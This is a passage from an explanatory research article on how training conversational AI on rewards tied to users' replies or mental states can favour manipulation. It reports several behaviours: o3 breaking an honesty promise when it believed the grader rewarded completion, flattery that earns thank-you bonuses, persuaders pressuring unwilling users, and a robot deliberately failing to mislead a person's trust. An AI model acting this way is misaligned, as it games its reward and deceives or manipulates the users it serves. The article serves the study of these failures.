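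More recent evidence suggests that some training does push models toward pursuing reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on artificial documents that made opposite claims about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores the model. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

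| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A habit of giving compliments wouldn't produce this pattern. But the graders in these experiments were automated and the tasks mostly involved coding, so the result may not carry over to models trained on participants' ratings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users.

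## Hidden user states that stay fixed and hidden user states that move

Many papers on training conversational models describe the user as the hidden state of a POMDP. By the three premises above, this gives the policy an incentive to change the user only if its messages can alter the hidden variable and the reward depends on that variable, either directly or through what the user does next. What a formulation rewards therefore depends partly on which variable it treats as hidden.

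The transition model determines whether the assistant can alter the hidden variable $z$. The variable may keep its initial value, change by a rule $T(z' \mid z)$ that does not involve the assistant, or change by a rule $T(z' \mid z, a)$ that includes the assistant's message $a$. The assistant can alter $z$ only in the third case, and only if different messages lead to different probabilities for $z'$.

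### Goals the assistant can only discover

The idea of a hidden user goal comes from telephone systems that often misheard their callers. The survey *Conversational Agents* (2022) points out that such a system can only estimate what the user wants or has just said. The standard reference is *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2007) by Jason Williams and Steve Young, who divided the hidden state into the user's goal, the user's last utterance and the dialogue history. An earlier paper, *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (presented at a conference in 2001 and dated 2013 in its online copy), already included the user's intention in the hidden state.

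According to a 2013 review by Young, Gašić and colleagues, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, these systems use a POMDP mainly to handle speech recognition errors. If the recognizer gives "Boston" a probability of 60% and "Austin" 40%, the system does better to ask again than to book a flight.

The mathematics would also allow a system to change what the user wants. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) gives the probability of the user's next intention as $P(i'_u \mid i_u, a_m, c)$, where $i_u$ is the current intention, $a_m$ the system's last action and $c$ the context. The probabilities in the model determine whether $a_m$ affects the next intention.

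*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* treats the user's goal as fixed. Its state consists of the conversation so far, $h^k$, and the goal, $g$, which has no turn index. A language model simulates the user and writes each message with probability $P_U(x^{k+1} \mid h^k, y^k, g)$, where $y^k$ is the assistant's latest response, so the assistant can influence the user's messages without changing the goal.

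The simulated user's goal affects the reward. In one task, the simulated user wants a particular article and has a summary of it, and the score measures how closely the assistant's draft matches the article's wording. In another, a simulated student reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit, and a judge checks the final answer against the solution to the full problem. Even if the assistant talked the simulated user into wanting something else, the score would still use the original article or problem.

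What pays in this setup is finding out the goal. Because the reward comes only at the end, the method trains an additional model to estimate how much each turn contributed. If turn $k$ has the estimate $\mathcal{R}^k$, one version of the method gives it the share

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}^k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{R}^j/\eta)}$$

of the final reward, where $\eta$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. With $\eta = 1$ and estimates of 2, 1 and 0, a final reward of 0.8 splits into about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. In a tutoring example, the assistant's first response received the highest estimate from training step 20 onward, which the paper attributes to the value of clearing up ambiguity early.

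In an invented example, a user wants either a formal or a casual cover letter, with equal probability. A casual letter scores 1 with a user who wants one, a formal letter scores 0.8 with a user who wants one, and the wrong style scores 0.4. Guessing "casual" scores 0.7 on average. Asking first carries a 0.1 penalty for the extra turn and scores $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, so the assistant should ask, provided the user's goal stays fixed.

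Now suppose that the goal can move, and that the score uses whatever the user wants at the end. The assistant can remark that employers prefer casual letters these days, which also costs 0.1 and converts nine out of ten users who wanted a formal one. It then earns

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5\,(0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.4) - 0.1 = 0.87$$

and persuading the user becomes better than asking, whether or not the remark is true. The scores for the letters are the same in both versions. Real users can be talked into things, so a fixed goal is a property of the training setup and not of the people the assistant will eventually serve.

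### Intent that changes on a schedule

A hidden goal can also change without the assistant having any influence over it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user gradually reveals details, revises them, or switches to a related task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

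The assistant causes none of these changes. Tack and colleagues build each conversation backward from an existing test problem, which becomes the user's final request. A language model invents earlier requests that could have led to it, and a scheduler decides in advance which change happens at which turn. In an optional version, a language model rewords the user's messages to fit the assistant's previous reply without changing their content. The original problem's automatic check then scores the assistant's final answer.

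The models scored lower when they had to follow these changes than when they received the same problems all at once. After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 98% to 82%. On a search task, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 36% to 15%. The experiment involved no training, but a policy trained on this score would gain by noticing that the user now wants Brooklyn. Steering the user toward Brooklyn wouldn't help, because the scheduler had settled the final request before the conversation began. With real users, noticing a change is harder to separate from causing one, since people often revise a request because of what the assistant has told them.

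### A reward for the user's final emotion

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model to comfort people by rewarding it for how a simulated user felt at the end. The simulator comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Each simulated user has a personality, a backstory, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. The user also has an emotion score from 0 to 100, which covers both mood and engagement in the conversation. Each turn goes as follows:

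1. The policy writes a message.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, works out what the message is trying to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention, and how the user would feel about it. It then chooses a change in emotion between −10 and +10.
3. The simulator adds this change to the score.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the user's reply in a tone that fits the new score, without giving away the hidden intention.

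The conversation ends after at most ten turns, or sooner if the user becomes fully satisfied or loses patience. If $e_T$ is the final emotion score, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

The hidden emotion is therefore designed to change, and it is the entire reward. This reward depends on the participant's state, even though a program plays the participant, because the same transcript could leave a user who wanted praise with an emotion score of 90 and one who wanted criticism with a score of 30.

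The hidden intention stays fixed, so there is also something for the policy to discover. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user feels blameless and wants the assistant to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for something they did. In these scenarios, about a quarter of the total, agreement or praise raises the reward whether or not the user deserves it. But in 132 scenarios, the user wants either a critical analysis of the problem or help reflecting on their own part in what happened, so flattering everyone isn't the best policy.

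On 100 new scenarios, training raised the average final emotion of users who talked to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations in which the user ended fully satisfied rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The trained model lost little of its general ability, and its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 77.8% to 76.6%. It used praise and empathy far more often than before and rarely gave advice.

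These scores come from the same simulator that supplied the reward, and they depend on how easily its users cheer up. Ordinary simulated users may respond well to general encouragement. Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding version, whose users reveal less about themselves and feel better only if the assistant addresses what they want. The same trained model scored 59.6 with the demanding users, compared with 79.2 with the ordinary ones.

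Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because written reasoning accompanies each change in emotion. That reasoning explains why the user feels better, but doesn't show whether the user has good reason to. Wang and colleagues also had a language model grade five conversational abilities, including empathy and the quality of suggestions, but none of these grades measures whether the user deserved the assistant's agreement.

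It is also unclear how well the simulated emotions match real ones. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and a questionnaire that counselors use to assess relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 both played the users and filled in the questionnaire from their simulated thoughts, so the correlation mostly shows that the model's judgments are consistent with each other.

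### A reward for progress toward a target state

Wang and colleagues reward whatever makes the user feel better. Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play, the method in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, instead rewards movement toward a state of mind that the designers choose in advance and use for every user in a task. In the charity task, this target includes intending to donate, believing that Save the Children is trustworthy, and wanting to help children. In the bargaining task, the target is for the seller to consider the buyer's offer acceptable and intend to close the deal.

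To measure progress, the method needs an estimate of the user's current state. Liu and colleagues first used GPT-4o on partial dialogues to describe the user's belief, desire and intention in words, with numbers for receptivity, confidence and how positive the user felt. They trained an estimator, the teacher, to predict these descriptions from the dialogue, the task's goal and, where available, a profile of the user. They then froze the teacher while the policy trained. A second estimator, the student, learned to imitate the teacher from the dialogue alone and gave the policy an estimate of the user's state.

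The teacher estimates the user's state for the reward, and the policy never sees these estimates. Liu and colleagues froze the teacher so that it would be harder for the policy to exploit than an estimator that adapts during training. A policy can still learn to exploit a frozen estimator's errors, as it can with any fixed evaluator.

The method turns each estimate into a vector. Let $z_0$ be the user's initial state, $z_t$ the current one and $z^\star$ the target. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, progress is

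$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0)^\top A\,(z^\star - z_0)}{(z^\star - z_0)^\top A\,(z^\star - z_0)}$$

where the matrix $A$ balances the verbal descriptions against the numbers. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. If receptivity were the only component and had risen from 0.2 to 0.6 with a target of 1.0, progress would be 0.5. The policy's reward for a turn is

$$r_t = w_{\text{prog}}\,(s_{t+1} - s_t) - w_{\text{inf}}\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_A^2$$

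where $\hat z_t$ is the student's estimate. The first term pays for moving the user, and the second penalizes conversations in which the student misreads them. Moving counts for more, with a weight of 1 against 0.25. Without discounting, the gains in progress add up to $s_T$, so the first term pays for where the user ends up, much as the emotion reward does.

But the teacher receives only text, so a real person who typed a donor's replies while privately unconvinced would earn the policy the same reward as a sincere one. The reward is about the user's mind but depends on it only through what the user writes.

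The simulated user is also a policy in training, and it is rewarded for resisting. In the charity task, it is also rewarded when a judge finds its replies rational, which discourages it from refusing everything. Against these resistant users, a small model trained with the full method secured a donation in 78.8% of 99 conversations, compared with 57.6% for a model trained only on example dialogues. If we count only successes in which the user's replies were mostly rational, the figures are 56.6% and 45.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

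In more than a quarter of its successes, the trained model got a donation from a user whose replies failed the rationality test, as one would expect from a reward for reaching the target regardless of the user's reasons. Ten of the 21 failures involved repeated pressure, and in some the model kept asking after the user had clearly said they couldn't afford it. No real users took part, although human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4o's descriptions and the rationality judge.

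### States that the score leaves out

A POMDP can include a mental state that changes without using that state to compute any score. *Think Before You Comfort* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that leads group conversations for elderly people with cognitive impairment. It defines the hidden state as the participants' emotions, engagement and thinking, and the reward $r(s,a)$ as a function of that state and the assistant's reply. In practice, the system generates several candidate replies and picks the one that scores best for safety, therapeutic strategy and empathy. The system computes that score from only the conversation and the candidate reply, and doesn't use it for training.

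*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a reward. The simulated user has moods, concerns and goals that change in response to the assistant. A second assistant, which can see this state, writes example answers, and the model learns to imitate them without seeing the state. The model may learn ways of influencing people if the examples contain them, but the training doesn't reinforce answers for the mental state they produce in the user.

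| Formulation | Hidden variable | Can the assistant alter it? | Does it affect the score? | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization* | User's goal | No | Yes | Finding out the goal |
| Tack and colleagues | Current request | No, it follows a schedule | Yes | Keeping up with changes |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Emotion | Yes | Yes, directly | Raising the final emotion |
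| Liu and colleagues | Beliefs, desires, intentions | Yes | Yes, as estimated from text | Moving the user to the target |
| Jiang, Li and colleagues | Emotion and cognition | Yes | Only in the formal definition | Replies that score well on the text |

### Trust that matters only through the task

Robotics offers a case in which the hidden state is movable and the designers deliberately kept it out of the reward. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a person and a robot clear a table with three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team's reward depends only on what happens to the objects:

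| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden variable is the person's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues estimated how trust changes using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and reported their trust after each step. The robot's successes raised trust and its failures lowered it, and people who trusted the robot more stepped in less often, especially for the glass. Trust therefore affects the reward only through the person's decision to step in.

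If $p$ is the probability that the person lets the robot try the glass, a robot that always succeeds earns $3p$ on average, so it gains by raising trust first. The policy that Chen and colleagues computed starts with the bottles, where people risk little by letting the robot try, and leaves the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in for the glass 31% less often with this policy than with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants stepped in 71% less often. The human-robot team's reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

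A robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten earns

$$p\,(0.1 \cdot 3 - 0.9 \cdot 9) = -7.8\,p$$

so it now gains from lowering trust. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues let such a robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The robot first reaches for the can to see whether the person steps in. If the person doesn't, it infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that they are more likely to take over when it reaches for the glass.

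For comparison, they computed a policy that maximizes trust. It starts with the glass because trust is lowest at the beginning, so the person is most likely to step in then and not see the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned an average team reward of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximized the team's reward. A robot trained on participants' trust ratings would be rewarded for protecting its reputation this way even when the task suffers.

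Task rewards don't guarantee honesty, however. The robot that fails on purpose gets the person to make the right decision about the glass by giving a false impression of how well it handles bottles. Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm can't speak, so it can't warn the person. Their model also represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, so it can't represent that the robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a later robot planner that is instead designed to give the person and the robot accurate beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. Both team performance and trust increased in the paper's experiments.

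## User replies in the transcript as an indirect route to the reward

A fixed evaluator can't see what a user thinks, but it can usually read the user's replies. In the forest chat, the person who believes the scrubland answer writes "thanks, that settles it". Someone who doubted the answer might have asked for a source instead. If an annotator takes thanks as a sign of a good conversation, the policy gets some reward because the person holds a false belief.

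The policy's message changes the user's mental state, which shapes the user's reply. The reply then becomes part of the transcript that the evaluator scores. This route restores the causal path that makes a control incentive possible, so the policy can get a higher transcript reward by changing the user.

### What a thank-you is worth

In the three-turn flattery example, a third-party reader who judges only the work gives 0.80 if the assistant never flatters and 0.60 if it flatters once. Warm users end the chat with a thank-you 90% of the time and neutral users 30% of the time. Now suppose this reader adds 0.5 whenever the chat ends with a thank-you.

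Without flattery, the expected score is $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.95$. After one flattering turn, the chance of a thank-you is 78%, and the expected score is again higher, at $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.78 = 0.99$.

| Flattering turns | Score for the work | Chance of a thank-you | Reader's score with bonus | Participant's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 30.0% | 0.950 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 78.0% | 0.990 | 0.840 |
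| 2 | 0.40 | 87.6% | 0.838 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 89.5% | 0.648 | 0.498 |

The reader's score is 0.15 higher than the participant's rating in every row. Warmth raises the chance of a thank-you by 0.6, so the 0.5 bonus for a thank-you adds an average of 0.3 to the reader's score, the same amount the participant adds for feeling warm. Training on either score therefore favors the same plan, even though the reader never interacted with the user.

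To find the smallest bonus $B$ that makes flattery pay, note that the first flattering turn loses 0.2 and raises the chance of a thank-you from 0.30 to 0.78, a gain of 0.48. It pays if

$$B > \frac{0.2}{0.48} \approx 0.42$$

A second flattering turn raises the chance of a thank-you by only 0.096, so it would need a bonus above 2.08. The first turn's threshold is higher here than the 0.25 it was when the participant supplied the rating, because a thank-you is an unreliable sign of warmth. If neutral users said thank you 80% of the time out of politeness, warmth would add only 0.1 to the chance of a thank-you, and the first turn's threshold would rise to 2.5.

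Real users also thank an assistant for solving their problem. That would raise the threshold too, since an assistant that skipped a step would lose some thanks. A reader who deducted more than 0.04 for obvious flattery would also make honest work the better plan. But if the assistant can add a compliment without skipping a step, any bonus for thanks is enough to favor adding it.

The assistant gets the bonus when the user says "thank you", whether or not the user feels any warmth. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes liking a response from acting on it, and assumes that signals such as copying an answer occur only if the user does both. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and 50% of those say thank you, so 30% of chats end in thanks. An assistant that always closes with "Did that help?" might get 90% of satisfied users to say thank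 you. The rate would rise to 54% without anyone being more satisfied. Something similar may have happened at Meta, where users often gave "Love" reactions to end a chat. Han and colleagues report that a model trained too hard to attract these reactions repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### How much a reply sways the reader

We made up the bonus of 0.5, but real evaluators are influenced by users' replies. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, took 100 responses from conversations about which film to watch and had 84 crowdworkers score them from 0 to 100. One version of the task showed the user's request and the response, and the other also showed what the user wrote next.

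| Median score | Without the reply | With the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 |
| Quality of explanation | 25 | 22 |

Seeing the reply often lowered the usefulness score, for instance because the user had already seen the film. For training, the difference in score between a user who accepts a response and one who rejects it matters more than whether replies raise or lower scores overall. Although the instructions asked only how well the response addressed the request, many workers who saw the reply gave high relevance scores to films that didn't fit the request if the user accepted them, and low scores to fitting films that the user disliked.

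This may be reasonable with films, because users are the authority on their own taste. When workers could see the user's reply, their usefulness scores agreed better with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction (the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66), though their relevance scores agreed slightly less well. But the person in the forest chat isn't an authority on what lives at the site. Siro and colleagues found that workers who didn't know a film relied on the user's reaction to it, and that fewer workers looked things up online to judge usefulness when they had the reply. An annotator of the forest chat might likewise read "thanks, that settles it" and skip the search that would have exposed the error.

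Replies also affect models that act as evaluators. In the film study, they changed the relevance and interestingness scores given by GPT-3.5, the only model tested, but hardly changed its usefulness scores. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a reward model to compare a chatbot response that the user had complained about with the chatbot's next response. The reward model preferred the next response 25% of the time when given only the original request, and 58% of the time when the complaint was added. Both tests compared the same responses, so adding the user's message was enough to reverse the model's overall preference.

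Some evaluations define success partly by whether the user accepts what the system suggests. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), annotators rated "task completion" by whether the system made suggestions that the user finally accepted. A system can score well on this measure by making better suggestions or by repeating a poor one until the user gives in.

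### Training on what users write back

Several methods use replies as the main signal of quality. The FED metric, which Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, introduced, works with imagined replies. It takes a language model trained on Reddit discussions and calculates how likely that model would be to answer a response with certain prepared sentences. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $r$ the response, the score is

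$$\sum_i \log P(p_i \mid c, r) - \sum_j \log P(n_j \mid c, r)$$

where the $p_i$ are positive sentences such as "Wow! Very interesting" and the $n_j$ are negative ones such as "That's really boring". The correlation with human judgments was 0.209 for single responses and 0.443 for whole conversations. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that a system could earn artificially high scores by writing whatever tends to bring out the prepared sentences, so they recommend the metric for checking and tuning models and not as a replacement for human evaluation.

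Real replies contain feedback too. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations with chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback, of which only 9 were positive. Users have more practical reason to correct a model than to thank it. The researchers then searched a much larger collection automatically and found about 174,000 examples, though in a test fewer than half of the examples the search identified matched what a human reader had marked. They trained three models on responses that had drawn praise or thanks, and a human judge preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the untrained versions were raw text predictors and might have improved with almost any sample of decent answers.

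Thanks can also reward the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples and saw users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. They also trained two models toward praised responses and away from criticized ones. Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of short questions rose from 3.09 to between 3.88 and 5.08, depending on the source of the conversations. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on that benchmark and fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3 on a harder one.

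The best comparison of different signals is in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). Pang, Roller and colleagues had 3.1 million messages from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and as many from its users. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far and the bot's message whether the user's next reply would show that signal. The bot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted behavior.

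| Signal in the user's next message | Lead over the original bot (points) | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that the bot whose messages were chosen to get any reply provoked users into answering once more. Annoyance is also a mental state, and a signal that counts every reply rewards the bot for annoying users if that keeps them typing. The joy signal looks much better, but the researchers point out that fewer controversial messages could also mean fewer conversations about serious matters such as social injustice. A user who has just learned something upsetting and important won't reply with joy.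 The bots also asked more questions under every signal, some of them off topic, perhaps to keep the user talking. These results came from choosing among 20 messages that the unchanged bot could already write, and reinforcement learning on the same signals could have stronger effects.

*RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) comes close to making change in the user an explicit goal. It proposes a reward model for a recommender system that uses a "Sentiment Delta", which appears to measure how the user's expressed feelings shift during the conversation.

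*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains a model on users' replies without labels or a reward model. The method shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier response. Training then reinforces words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. If a user asks for a yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words become less likely. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and did slightly better on the other benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on the same test but did somewhat worse in mathematics and coding.

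Under idealized assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this method maximizes the user's hidden reward function. But a reply expresses the user's judgment after reading the response. If the response has persuaded the user of something false, a satisfied reply may well reinforce the words that persuaded them. Their experiment couldn't show whether this happens, because it used logs of users talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the model in training had no influence on what those users wrote.

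### When the reward is the user's "yes"

Persuasion is the extreme case, because all the reward comes through the user's reply. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 if the user's last message agrees to a proposal and 0 otherwise. The program meets every condition in the definition of a fixed evaluator, but an accurate argument that leaves the user unconvinced gets a reward of 0.

The program gives the same reward whether a user says yes out of conviction or just to end the conversation. If an assistant convinces 30% of users, and 10% of the others say yes just to end the conversation, the average reward is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$. If the assistant becomes so insistent that 40% of the unconvinced users say yes, the average reward rises to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, although the assistant has convinced nobody else.

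Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, tried to exclude such surrenders. Their system guides simulated visitors to a financial website toward a meeting with an adviser, and learns which of four sales pitches to use with which visitors. It earns a reward of 1 only if the visitor agrees to the meeting and the visitor's self-reported resistance has clearly fallen. It also earns a reward on each turn that resistance drops. The system got 78.1% of visitors to agree under these terms, compared with 46.1% for a language model that had only written instructions.

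Part of that gain may be an artifact, because the system also limited which resistance scores the simulated visitor could report. A visitor whose resistance was falling could not report a rise on the next turn. This limit did not apply with the comparison model. The system also did worse with some visitors. Among those playing a bereaved person, agreement fell from 90.1% to 65.6%. Liss and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors would be better off researching retirement plans on their own, but the reward for choosing a pitch counts only agreement to meet an adviser.

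A developer can measure a simulated person's mental state more directly than through their replies. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader against a language model with fixed weights. After each turn, they took three measurements from the probabilities this model assigned to possible answers and used them as rewards. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best simplified version of the method and 25.8% for the best existing model. Developers can't take these measurements from real people, so a system trained on real people would have to rely on what they write or do.

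A small model can learn this kind of persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a 3-billion-parameter model significantly more persuasive to other models, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time.

### Hiding the replies

The obvious remedy is to remove the user's replies from what the evaluator sees. In the thank-you example, the scores go back to 0.80 without flattery and 0.60 with one flattering turn, so honest work scores higher. Leaving the replies in and telling the evaluator to grade only the assistant's text isn't enough. The crowdworkers in the film study were told to judge how well the response fit the request, and the user's acceptance still swayed many of them.

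The assistant's own text can also reveal a hidden reply. If the assistant writes "I'm so glad that helped!", a reader will assume the user was pleased. A policy could learn to write this after every answer, and the reader could not check whether it was true.

How the evaluator learned to score also matters. Pang and colleagues' classifiers score a message without access to the next reply, but they have learned from millions of examples which messages get which replies. Suppose such a classifier correctly gives a thank-you a probability of 0.78 after one flattering turn and 0.30 after none, and the reader adds 0.5 times that probability to the score. The scores are again 0.99 with the flattering turn and 0.95 without it. The individual user's state no longer affects the score, but training still favors the flattering message because the classifier has learned how it affects people.

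Even if the evaluator has learned nothing from user replies, a change in the user's mental state can still affect the reward, because it changes what the user asks for and therefore what the assistant writes later. In the forest chat, the person who believed the scrubland answer went on to ask about jobs and roads, which are easy questions to answer well. A person with doubts might have asked for a survey of the species on the site.

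Suppose the assistant's second message scores 0.9 if the user's request is easy and 0.5 if it is hard. After an accurate first message, 70% of users make the hard request, so the second message scores $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$ on average. After a confident falsehood, only 20% make it, and the average is 0.82. The falsehood raises the average by 0.20 even if the evaluator reads only the assistant's text. It therefore earns a higher total score unless the evaluator deducts at least 0.20 from the first message, and an evaluator who can't check the site probably won't. Discouraging users from attempting anything difficult would raise the score in the same way.

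Hiding replies also discards information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise responses that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. A judge that saw only the original request often missed the improvement. In cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. (These figures are approximate, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic decisions about what counted as fixed.)

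A compromise is to give the evaluator a short statement of what the user needs. Siro and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed more with each other when they saw an automatically generated statement like this, even without the whole dialogue. To keep the user's replies from affecting the reward, a developer would have to write the statement from the user's first request alone, because a summary that included later messages would let the assistant's effect on the user influence the evaluation.

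### Fixing the replies or stopping before them

A developer can also keep the user's replies fixed instead of hiding them. In a replay, the user's messages come from a logged conversation and stay the same whatever the policy writes. If the log ends with a thank-you, the reader with the bonus gives 1.30 without flattery and 1.10 with one flattering turn. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.80 and 0.60. Honest work scores 0.20 higher either way because flattery can't produce a thank-you that wasn't in the log. Replay also removes the gain from getting the user to make easier requests.

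The logged replies soon stop making sense as responses to the policy's new messages. If the policy now tells the person in the forest chat that endangered species live on the site, the person in the log still cheerfully asks what the town would gain. The policy isn't trained on the reaction its message would have caused, and the evaluator has to judge a conversation that would not have happened. Nie and colleagues trained only the final response to each logged history, which avoids this problem because no reply has to follow.

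Replay also gives up the attraction of learning from users, which is that a deployed model can keep learning from its own exchanges. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, but they expect "major gains" from this kind of continual loop. In such a loop, the policy's messages influence the user replies it later learns from, so those replies can again be an indirect route to the reward.

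With a horizon of one turn, the evaluator scores the message before the user answers, so in the example a flattering turn earns nothing and solving a step earns 0.2. A message also gets no credit for making the next request easier. But a short horizon keeps the user's reply from affecting the reward only if the scored turn ends before that reply. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a persuader for a single argument by measuring, after the other party's next message, how far that party has moved toward the target claim, so one exchange is enough to reward a change of mind. The provocative messages from BlenderBot suggest that a classifier trained to predict replies also rewards a message for its effect on the user, even with a horizon of one turn.

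A strict one-turn horizon also undervalues good questions, such as the one about tone in Wu and colleagues' article-writing example. To reward such questions, developers have to let the score depend on later turns, which also reflect any other effects the assistant's message had on the user.

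## Which moment's judgement counts when the rater changes

If a conversation changes the person who rates it, the rating depends on when they give it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would satisfy her earlier wishes but annoy her now. The assistant might also learn that soothing Alice's health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. If it soothed her, she would rate it highly, though her earlier self might call it manipulative.

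Once someone has decided who gives the rating and when, the POMDP model of a conversation predicts which messages training will favor, but it doesn't help with choosing the rater or the timing.

### One reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues developed the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) to make the choice explicit. The person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers the same ground as the mental state $m$. (The letter $\theta$ no longer stands for the policy's parameters.) Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, the score that a person in that state would give to action $a$ when it leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. The transition

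$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together. An action can therefore change both what happens and the standard by which the person judges it.

Their main example is Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state, where he is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one.

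| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

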